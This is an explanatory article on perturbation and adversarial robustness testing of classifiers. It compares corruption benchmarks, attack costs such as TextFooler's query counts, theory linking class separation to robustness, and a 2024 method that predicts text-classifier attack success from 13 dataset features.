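# Predicting model robustness from dataset properties instead of testing every perturbation

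## What is perturbation testing, and what would it mean to predict its result?

Perturbation testing measures how well a machine-learning model handles variation in its inputs. A tester takes inputs with known correct answers, alters each one in a controlled way that should leave the correct answer unchanged, runs the model on the altered versions and counts the failures. Each alteration is called a perturbation, and a model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct, or at least stay the same. High scores on unaltered data are a poor guide to robustness. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes vision models that misclassify pictures when the lighting or weather changes, and language models that fail on misspelt words. Testing for such failures is slow, and a thorough test can take millions of model runs. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that need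 less computation and could predict the result, especially properties of the dataset.

A model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a tester gives it the review "The plot is thin, but I loved every minute." The correct answer is positive, and it stays positive when the tester swaps two letters so that "loved" becomes "lvoed". If the model now answers "negative", the tester records an error. The same test works on images. If a program adds artificial fog to a photograph of a toucan, a person still sees a toucan, so the tester also records an error if the classifier's answer changes to "pelican".

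Some testers compare the model's new answer with the correct one, while others compare it with the model's earlier answer. A classifier that mistakes the toucan for a pelican both before and after the fog is added is wrong by the first measure but stable by the second.

### Corruption, rewording and attack

Corruptions are the kind of damage that inputs pick up in ordinary use, and the tester chooses them without regard to the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides the standard collection for images, with programs for 15 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression. The equivalent for text is random typing errors. The tester measures the model's average accuracy across corruptions that approximate what it would encounter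 in the world.

Rewording that preserves meaning matters most for language models, because people ask for the same thing in many ways. Whether a rewording preserves the meaning is a matter of judgement. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions, changed the worked examples in the prompt and added random strings. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, though this changes the run rather than the input.

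An adversarial attack is a search. A program looks for a change that makes one given model fail on one given input, and it uses the model's responses to guide the search. Attackers differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, as Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, explain, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters; in a black-box attack the attacker has only the outputs that come back for chosen inputs. (Gupta and Passerone also discuss distribution shift, such as medical scans from different equipment and different patients. Those are new inputs and not altered copies of old ones, so they fall outside perturbation testing as defined here.)

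An attack and a corruption test can give different results for the same input without either being wrong. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of two inputs. The model's answer stays correct under 99% of small changes to the first input, but under only 1% of small changes to the second. A worst-case measure puts both inputs in the same class because at least one small change to each causes a failure. Random changes would almost never reveal a failure for the first input, but would reveal one almost immediately for the second.

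### The measures, on ten inputs

Suppose the tester has ten reviews and runs the sentiment model on four versions of each: the original, a copy with random typos, a rewording, and a version produced by an attack.

| Review | Original | Random typos | Reworded | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4, 5, 6 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
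| 8 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | wrong | not attacked |
| Number right | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed inputs, is 90%. Accuracy under perturbation is 80% for the typos and 70% for the rewording. Arif and colleagues define accuracy under perturbation as the fraction of test inputs on which the model remains correct under one stated perturbation. They score a whole suite of tests by averaging these fractions, which gives 75% here.

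Attack success rate has a different denominator. The attack leaves review 10 alone, because the model was already wrong about it, and succeeds on six of the other nine, so the rate is 6/9, or 67%. In terms of accuracy:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy after attack) / clean accuracy

Published figures follow the same formula. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) lists a classifier with a clean accuracy of 90.60% and an accuracy after attack of 5.90%, and (90.60 − 5.90) / 90.60 gives the 93.49% success rate listed beside them. Because the formula divides by clean accuracy, it can make a weak model look more robust than it is. If a model gets only four of the ten originals right and keeps three of them after the attack, the attack's success rate is only 25%, but the model's accuracy after attack is the same 30%.

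Output consistency is the share of inputs on which the model gives equivalent answers under every tested wording and setting, whether or not those answers are correct. Across the originals, the typos and the rewordings, only reviews 1 to 6 qualify, so consistency is 60%. Consistency reflects changes that can cancel out in accuracy. The typos changed three answers but lowered accuracy by only 10 points, because review 10 went from wrong to right while reviews 8 and 9 went from right to wrong. Consistency is also a strict measure, since adding a configuration can lower it but never raise it. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues required agreement across 24 configurations.

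Loss increase uses the model's confidence. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, so the loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on reviews 1 to 9 and 0.4 on review 10, for an average loss of 0.19. With typos, the probability falls to 0.8 on reviews 1 to 7 and to 0.3 on reviews 8 and 9, and rises to 0.6 on review 10. The average loss is now 0.45, an increase of 0.26. Part of the increase comes from reviews 1 to 7, where no answer changed. Han and colleagues count misclassifications, but they cite earlier researchers who averaged the loss over the neighbourhood of an input.

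Which of two models counts as more robust can depend on the measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model by dividing its errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and averaging over corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 and the later ResNet-50 scores 76.7, a clear improvement. But ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption adds, their figures suggested that robustness had declined from AlexNet to ResNet. Anyone predicting robustness therefore has to specify which measure they are predicting.

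### Exhaustive over what?

Exhaustive testing means running every perturbation, severity and combination on a stated finite list against every test input. Someone has to choose that list, and testing everything on it gives no certainty about a corruption that was left out. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark has 15 corruptions at five severities, plus four extra corruptions, and many later users run all 19. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports results on those 19 and on another 10 chosen to look different from them. *SwordBench* (2026) stops at severity 4 because severity 5 often hides the object, and an image with no visible object arguably no longer has a correct answer. *LAION-C* (2025) applies six corruptions at five severities to 4,368 images.

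Some sets of perturbations are too large to test in full. Small numerical changes to an image form a continuum, so a tester can only sample them. Han and colleagues found that, for small image classifiers, the estimate settled only after about 10,000 random samples per image, and they cite earlier work that used 100,000. A sentence also has too many possible rewordings to list.

Even a modest list is expensive. ImageNet, the photograph collection underneath ImageNet-C, has 50,000 validation images, a figure that *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives along with the history of the set. The arithmetic is then

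15 corruptions × 5 severities × 50,000 images = 3,750,000 model runs

for a single model, against 50,000 runs for its clean accuracy. With 19 corruptions the total is 4.75 million. None of this includes combinations such as fog with motion blur, which multiply the count again. Testers cut corners as a result: the evaluation in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used random subsets of 100,000 corrupted images to keep the computation feasible.

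### Why an attack costs more

A corruption test runs the model once per corrupted input, but an attack needs many runs because each step depends on the model's response to the previous one. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such attack, TextFooler. It first deletes each word of the text in turn, querying the model each time, to find the words that most affect the answer. Then it takes the most important word, collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and queries the model with each remaining substitute. If a substitute changes the answer, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the substitute that most lowers the model's confidence and moves on to the next most important word.

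This cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model at the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% on a set of one-sentence film reviews. It took an average of 166 queries per review, for texts of about 20 words. Full-length film reviews took 1,134 queries each, and news articles of about 885 words took 4,403. Testing one image on every corruption in ImageNet-C takes 75 runs, so attacking one full-length review takes about 15 times as many. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size.

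Anyone can download the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and reuse them on every new model, but an attack has to be rerun for each model. Attacks also take more computation against robust models, because the search runs longer before it succeeds or stops. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference*, TextFooler needed 440 queries per text against an ordinary classifier and 909 against one defended with FreeLB.

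With white-box access, the attacker can follow the model's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to do the most harm, but the search is still iterative. AutoAttack, a package of four image attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), uses 100 iterations per run of its white-box attacks, and each iteration of even the fastest one requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. The package combines several attacks because they succeed on different images. A failed attack therefore shows only that one search, on one budget, found nothing, and no attack result is exhaustive in the sense above.

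### What could take the place of the tests

A robustness predictor is a formula or trained model that estimates the results of perturbation tests without running them. They differ mainly in what must exist before anyone can use them.

Predicting robustness from dataset properties requires the least from the user. Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, compute 13 numbers from a set of labelled training texts, including the average length, the count of distinct words and how far apart the classes lie. From these they estimate the average success rate of four attacks on a model before anyone has trained it on those texts. The user needs only the data, but has to train a small neural network because its error rate is one of the 13 numbers. Building the predictor requires far more, because for each dataset it learns from, the builder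 has to train a full model and attack it.

Measuring clean accuracy requires a trained model, a labelled test set and one run per input. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a language model that has mastered a task will also answer it consistently. Similarly, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a statistical analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, reports that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style. Predicting consistency from performance saves fewer runs than it appears to, at least in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' work, because their main performance score is an average over all 24 configurations and so already requires the perturbed runs. A user with only one clean run per question would have a less precise score to predict from.

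The remaining option is to run a small part of the tests and predict the rest. This requires a trained model, a labelled test set and some perturbed runs. Arif and colleagues test one or two perturbations at a time and estimate the outcome when three or four act together.

A predictor can distinguish two models only if its inputs differ between them. If two models of the same type are trained on the same data, one more carefully than the other, a predictor that uses only dataset properties must give them the same score. Clean accuracy may separate them, but it is a single number, so it cannot show that a model handles fog well and blur badly. Partial tests can show both kinds of difference, but they require extra test runs.

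### How to judge a prediction

Suppose that a predictor estimates the attack success rate for five datasets, and that a tester then runs the attacks.

| Dataset | Measured (%) | Predicted (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| C | 58 | 63 | 5 |
| D | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| E | 90 | 88 | 2 |

The mean absolute error, the average of the last column, is 3.6 points. It is in the same units as the predicted value, so a user can compare it directly with the margin that matters for a decision.

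Correlation measures how closely the predicted and measured values rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.99. A constant error does not affect it. If every prediction were 20 points higher, the correlation would still be 0.99, but the mean absolute error would grow to 20 points.

R² is the share of the variation in the measured values that the predictor accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the measured values from their mean)

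The squared errors add up to 74 and the squared distances to 2,728, which gives an R² of 0.97. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. Unlike correlation, R² falls when every prediction is off by the same amount, and the extra 20 points lower it to 0.24.

But this predictor ranks C and D in the wrong order, predicting an attack success rate of 63% on C and 57% on D when attacks succeed more often on D. The mistake barely lowers R², which measures squared error relative to the variation across all five datasets. That variation is large because A and E are very far apart. On C and D alone, the same predictions give an R² of −5.25, much worse than guessing the mean. A high R² over a wide range of cases is therefore good evidence that a predictor can tell easy cases from hard ones, but weak evidence that it can rank two similar ones.

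The source of the new dataset also matters. Dang and colleagues call it interpolation when the new dataset is similar to those the predictor learned from, and extrapolation when it is very different, as when a predictor trained on sentiment data is applied to fake news. If A to E are all samples of film and product reviews, an error of 3.6 points may well hold for the next sample of reviews. For a set of customer questions to a bank, the same predictor might predict 45% where the attacks achieve 70%, an error of 25 points, and the table would not have shown this risk. Interpolation is also easier to pass by a shortcut, because a predictor can recognise the source of a dataset and repeat the value it saw for that source before.

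The problem with C and D also occurs in real results. Across nine language models and six datasets, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that performance accounts for 92.4% of the variance in output consistency, with a fitted line that rises 1.05 points for every point of performance. The datasets vary widely in difficulty, from film reviews, which are easy for every model, to graduate-level science problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance. The line predicts a difference of about one point in consistency, but the measured values were 78% and 56%.

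## Why might the data determine how robust a model can be?

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and a perturbation causes an error when it moves an input across a boundary. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary depends partly on where training put the boundary, but also on how close the classes are to one another in the data. Most of the theory concerns adversarial attacks on images, where the attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance.

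### Classes that lie far apart

Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call such data r-separated, and they prove that some classifier gets every input right and keeps its answer when the input moves by up to r. Their classifier assigns each point to the class whose nearest member is closest. The proof takes an input x from class A and moves it by less than r, to a new point x′:

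- x′ is less than r from class A, because x itself is that close.
- x′ is more than r from every member of every other class, because those members are at least 2r from x and the move covered less than r of that distance.

Class A is still the nearest class, so the answer does not change.

The same is true of points on a line. Suppose class A contains 1 and 2, and class B contains 6 and 7. The closest pair from different classes is 2 and 6, so r is 2, and the classifier from the proof has its boundary at 4. The input 2 can move anywhere below 4 without causing an error. A classifier with its boundary at 2.1 also gets all four inputs right, but it fails if 2 moves to 2.2. Both classifiers have a clean accuracy of 100%, so a training method that rewards only correct answers rewards them equally.

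Closeness between classes, however, limits every classifier's robustness. If class A had a member at 2 and class B a member at 3, a perturbation of 0.5 could move either one to 2.5, and any label the classifier gave that point would be wrong for one of them.

Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack size in the table is the most an attacker may change any pixel.

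| Dataset | Attack size | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, best robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 86.0% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 2.7% | 63.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 7.9% | 82.3% |

Apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, every distance is more than twice the attack size. Some classifier could therefore withstand every permitted attack on these images, but most of the trained networks fall far short of that. Separation also doesn't correctly rank the datasets by robustness. Relative to the attack size, the classes of CIFAR-10 are twice as far apart as those of SVHN, yet the best network does worse on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the larger of two networks achieved the 86.0%.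 The smaller one, with ordinary training on the same images, reached 59.8%, although their clean accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point.

Part of the explanation is that the classifier in the proof needs the distance to every member of the class, including those nobody has collected, while a training method has only a sample. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with adversarial training, which attacks the training images and trains the network to classify the altered copies, withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods are at fault and that the data don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, raised the best CIFAR-10 result from 48.6% to 52.3%.

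Better training may not always be enough to make a model robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) contains a theorem called "No Free Robustness". For any dataset size, there is a family of two-class problems in which each problem has a classifier with 100% accuracy under attack, and a learning algorithm can find a classifier with 100% clean accuracy from the data. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack across the family, which is about chance. So even when a robust classifier exists and the task is easy to learn, a trained model will not necessarily be robust. The problems are artificial, however, and the theorem does not show that photographs behave this way.

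### The limit from concentration of measure

A more pessimistic line of theory starts from the errors a model already makes. An attacker who can move an input by a distance ε succeeds on every input within ε of one that the model misclassifies. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all inputs lie close to any region that holds even 1% of the probability. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and where it holds, no classifier with a noticeable error rate can be robust.

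For inputs that follow a standard normal distribution, the limit has an exact formula, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, take as their starting point. If a share α of inputs is misclassified, then the share that is wrong or can be made wrong is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z, and ε is ordinary straight-line distance. For α = 5%, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645. A perturbation of size 1 therefore raises the share to at least 26%, size 2 to 64% and size 3 to 91%. These are the figures for the most favourable error region, everything on one side of a flat plane, and any other shape does at least as badly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a typical point of a normal distribution in that many dimensions is about 55 from the centre. A change of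 about 5% of that length is enough to defeat the classifier on nine inputs out of ten.

Real images do not follow a normal distribution, so the limit has to be measured. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for the error region that grows least when it expands by ε. Nobody can search all possible regions, so they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, and counted the test images in or within ε of that region. They chose the region's size to roughly match the clean error of an adversarially trained classifier from Madry and colleagues (2018).

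On MNIST, a region containing 1.35% of the test images grew to contain 8.28%. The real classifier was close to this estimated limit, with a clean error of 1.20% and an error under attack of 10.70%. On CIFAR-10, a region containing 14.22% of the test images grew to contain 29.21%, but the real classifier's error rose from 12.70% to 52.96% under attack, so concentration could account for only part of its vulnerability.

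Sampling error aside, these estimates can only make the limit on robustness look stricter than it is. Any region the search finds shows that the true limit is at least that lenient, so a better search can only loosen the estimate. By searching among planes instead of boxes, Prescott and colleagues raised the estimate of the robustness that concentration permits on CIFAR-10 from about 82% to above 93%, for attacks of size 8/255 (0.031). They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of image classifiers' vulnerability.

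*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects adversarial robustness, lists measuring concentration as a way to estimate a dataset's intrinsic robustness. Intrinsic robustness is the best that any classifier with a given error rate could achieve. If 93% were used to predict a trained model's robustness, it would be more than 40 points too high for both Madry's classifier and the best CIFAR-10 network in the table above.

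### Data in small regions

Concentration of measure is most damaging when the data spread over the whole input space. Natural images, such as photographs of cats, occupy only a tiny part of it, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the space. Specifically, if a classifier has an error of at most δ under perturbations of size ε, then at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions.

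An input that withstands every perturbation of size ε must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, which leaves little room for robust inputs. For example, removing an outer layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 leaves 98% of its area in two dimensions, but only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume in 3,072 dimensions.

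Two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add the condition that at most a share γ of any class may lie within 2ε of another class's region. A classifier then exists whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. This is the separation argument with an allowance for exceptions, which makes it more realistic for datasets with a few ambiguous or mislabelled images.

None of this contradicts the theorems about unavoidable errors, because "concentration" has a different meaning there, as Pal and colleagues explain. Data spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball show strong concentration of measure, since almost all of the data are close to any sizeable region, but they are not concentrated in Pal's sense, because they fill the space. In another example from Pal and colleagues, one class is packed tightly around a point on a sphere and the other is spread over the rest.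 An earlier theorem on unavoidable errors gives no useful limit there, and a single plane separates the classes robustly. People recognise photographs despite small changes, which suggests that natural images are concentrated in the sense that permits robustness.

Like Yang's, this result shows that a robust classifier can exist, but Pal and colleagues offer no general method for finding it. They also point out an exception for imbalanced datasets. If 95% of a dataset's images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has 95% accuracy under any attack, whatever the geometry of the data. A robustness predictor that ignores class balance would miss this exception.

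### The same pictures with different pixel values

If the geometry of the data affects robustness, changing it without changing the task should change robustness. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They altered every image in a dataset, trained new networks on the altered images and attacked those networks on test images altered in the same way. The images stayed recognisable, and the attack size was fixed at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

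MNIST images are almost pure black and white. Ding and colleagues either rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 or smoothed the edges of the digits into grey. CIFAR-10 images have many intermediate values, and here they used saturation, which pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At level p = 2, the pixel values don't change. At p = 8, pixel values of 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.22 and 0.78, so the difference between them grows from 0.10 to 0.56. Levels below 2 pull the values towards mid-grey.

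| Version of the dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
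| CIFAR-10, saturation 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Between the original CIFAR-10 and saturation level 16, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks fell by about two points, while the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose by 36. Ding and colleagues also varied the brightness of images using gamma correction, which replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. The clean accuracy of ordinary networks hardly changed, but accuracy under attack varied widely. Two datasets of the same objects, photographed at different exposures, could therefore produce models that differ in robustness.

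Altering the images in a reversible way cannot change the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could undo the alteration and then classify as before. Accuracy under attack can change, however, because the attacker modifies the image after the alteration, and undoing the alteration can magnify the attack.

Ding and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first coordinate is above ½. In the other, it depends on whether the sum of all the coordinates is above d/2. Each task has a perfect classifier. An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε can make that classifier mislabel a fraction 2ε of inputs in the first task, and at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) in the second. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 8/255, those fractions are about 6% in the first task and at least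 about 92% in the second.

Any property computed from the inputs alone is identical for the two tasks. The smallest distance between the classes is also identical, at zero, because the classes touch in both tasks. The tasks differ in how many inputs lie near the boundary, so a predictor of robustness would need something closer to the distribution of the inputs' distances from the boundary than to a minimum distance.

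The average distance between classes does not fully predict robustness. Ding and colleagues measured this distance by averaging over the examples closest to another class, and found that it rose and fell with robustness across their altered datasets. They then reduced the contrast of the original MNIST and a black-and-white version until both had the same inter-class distance as a smoothed version, 7.12. Accuracy under attack was 91.3% for the smoothed version, 94.6% for the original and 98.6% for the black-and-white one. Letting the attack push pixels beyond the permitted range made almost no difference, so saturated images do not seem to be safer just because their pixels are already at the edge of that range and leave the attacker less room.

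A dataset's difficulty can't replace these measures for predicting robustness. With ordinary training, models reached 92.7% clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With adversarial training, they reached 65.3% accuracy under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the same pictures to outlines, the task became harder and clean accuracy fell to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%.

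A useful dataset property must therefore respond to changes in pixel values, and it should be computed on the preprocessed images the model receives. The number of images, the number of classes and the class balance are the same in every version of CIFAR-10 in the table, so no formula based only on them could predict the 36-point rise. Distances between classes provide some information about robustness. Label sharpness, which measures how far similar images have different labels, is based on the same idea, as are the class-separation features that Dang and colleagues compute for text.

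### Patterns in the data and faults in the model

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential account of what an attack changes in an image, which geometry leaves mostly unexplained. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy that correlation. A faint texture that happens to be more common in pictures of cats can be both. A network that learns to rely on the texture is accurate on clean images, but an attacker can fool it by adding the texture to a picture of a dog without any visible change.

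The main evidence comes from an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They altered images to make a network give a chosen wrong answer, labelled each image with that answer, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the training set is full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have added something that also predicts the label in ordinary images.

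If all attacks worked like this, vulnerability would depend largely on which patterns the data contain, but Crawford and colleagues argue that some attacks exploit faults in one particular network, which they call adversarial bugs. To distinguish the two kinds of attack, they trained four more copies of the network on the same data from different random starting points and tested them on the attacked images. Because such copies tend to learn the same patterns, an attack that also shifts their answers has probably changed a pattern in the data. If their answers barely change, the attack has exploited a fault in the original network. The score for this test is 0 when the copies respond identically to the original and attacked images, and 1 when their responses differ as much as they do for typical clean images from the two classes.

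On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So attacks on this network mostly exploited its faults when they were small and patterns in the data when they were large. With adversarial training, the share was still 37% at 8/255. The split depends on the cut-off. At 1/255, only 23% of the attacks scored below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues describe the two kinds of attack as ends of a continuum. Their method assumes that copies of a network end up with similar boundaries, which may not hold for every architecture or dataset.

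A separate test supports the distinction. Some attacks were designed to leave the copies' answers unchanged. When the attacked images were then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured, the network returned to its original answer in 86% of cases, compared with 5% for ordinary attacks.

Faults of this kind limit how accurate any predictor that uses only the data can be. Crawford and colleagues also trained the network with sharpness-aware minimization, a method for finding parameters that can change slightly with little harm. Accuracy under the 1/255 attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64% to 28%. The average perturbation needed to alter the patterns themselves did not change. Because both networks learned from the same images, such a predictor would have to give them the same accuracy, and the best single prediction, 72.8%, would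 be 6.3 points off for each.

Training also affects which patterns a network uses, so the data alone can be a much weaker guide to its robustness. On the same data, with perturbations of size 8/255, ordinary training gave 0.7% accuracy under attack and adversarial training gave 61.6%, so no single prediction can be within 30 points of both. Building a separate predictor for each training method avoids most of this problem. Another copy of the network trained the same way would fail on different images, but if it failed about equally often, its overall accuracy under attack would still be predictable.

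If two inputs with different labels are less than 2r apart, no model can assign the correct label everywhere within r of each one, so a dataset with many such pairs puts an upper limit on any model's robustness. For a particular trained model, theory suggests only that robustness should usually be higher when the classes lie further apart relative to the size of the attack, if the architecture, training method and attack are held fixed. No theorem here converts a measured distance into an attack success rate, so predicting that rate requires training and attacking models on many datasets and fitting a formula to the results.

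## How well do dataset properties predict attacks on text classifiers?

Dang and colleagues introduced this method for text classifiers in 2024. They trained classifiers on 500 small datasets, attacked each classifier, and fitted a predictor that estimates the attacks' average success rate from 13 properties of the dataset. For BERT, the estimates were off by an average of 4.5 points on collections of text absent from the predictor's training data. The models date from 2019 and 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The 500 datasets also come from only nine collections, so they provide less evidence than 500 independent datasets would.

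### From nine corpora to 500 datasets

The starting material is nine public corpora, or collections of labelled texts.

| Corpus | Texts and labels | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | News articles, by topic | 4 |
| Yahoo Answers | Questions with answers, by topic | 10 |
| DBpedia | Encyclopedia entries, by type of subject | 14 |
| Amazon Full, Amazon Polarity | Product reviews, by star rating or as positive/negative | 5, 2 |
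| Yelp Full, Yelp Polarity | Business reviews, by star rating or as positive/negative | 5, 2 |
| Banking77 | Customers' questions to a bank, by purpose | 77, merged |
| TweetEval emoji | Tweets, by the emoji that goes with them | 22, merged |

For the last two, Dang and colleagues merged the classes to match the class counts of the other corpora, choosing 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 classes at random for each dataset. They merged classes by label number, so the emoji in a merged class need not have anything in common. To get four classes of emoji, for instance, they merged about five consecutive labels into each class and discarded the texts with the last two labels.

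In most machine-learning problems one example is one text, but here one example is a whole dataset. The procedure was:

1. For each corpus, set aside one test set of 100 texts.
2. Pick a corpus at random and draw 900 training texts and 100 validation texts from it, avoiding the test set.
3. Compute the 13 features from the training texts.
4. Fine-tune a model such as BERT on the training texts. Fine-tuning means further training, on a specific task, of a model that has already learned from a large amount of general text.
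5. Run four attacks on the model, using the test set of that corpus, and average their success rates.
6. Return to step 2 until there are 500 rows, each with 13 features and one success rate, then fit a predictor to the rows.

This gives about 55 rows per corpus. Of the four attacks, DeepWordBug alters characters within words, while BERT-Attack, PWWS and TextFooler replace whole words.

Dang's target, the average attack success rate, doesn't distinguish between a model that fails after a single word is replaced and one that fails only after many replacements, although the second is more robust. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), which tests defences on some of the same corpora, also reports the share of words that each attack had to replace to capture this difference.

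The 13 features fall into four groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Embedding distribution | Mean distance between classes, Fisher ratio, Calinski-Harabasz index, Davies-Bouldin index, number of clusters |
| Label distribution | Number of classes, skewness, kurtosis |
| Learnability | Error rate of a small neural network that reads the text character by character |
| Token statistics | Average, smallest and largest number of tokens per text, number of distinct tokens |

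An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Here, each embedding has 512 numbers and comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The first three embedding features use the labels to measure how far apart the classes are. The other two group the texts by position, without using the labels. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model splits its input into.

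Skewness and kurtosis are odd choices for labels because they describe the shape of a distribution of quantities, while the number assigned to a news category is only a name. Renumbering the categories can change both values. When the classes are equally common, kurtosis depends only on the number of classes (1 for two classes, 1.64 for four and 1.79 for fourteen), so it mostly duplicates the class count, which is already a feature.

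The main predictor is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts datasets by yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether a dataset has more than 5,000 distinct tokens, and predicts the average success rate of the training rows with the same answers. A forest therefore can't predict a success rate outside the range it was fitted to. Dang and colleagues also tried linear regression and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

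### The results

For interpolation, Dang and colleagues split the 500 rows at random, with 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, and repeated this 200 times. For extrapolation they split the corpora instead, with five for fitting, two for validation and two for testing. The random forest gave these results:

| Model | R², interpolation | Mean absolute error, interpolation | R², extrapolation | Mean absolute error, extrapolation |
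|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.904 | 3.7 points | 0.885 | 4.5 points |
| RoBERTa | 0.972 | 2.5 points | 0.900 | 4.4 points |
| ELECTRA | 0.686 | 4.7 points | 0.864 | 3.9 points |
| GPT-2 | 0.890 | 2.2 points | 0.794 | 5.1 points |
| BART | 0.995 (probably a misprint) | 2.2 points | 0.813 | 3.6 points |

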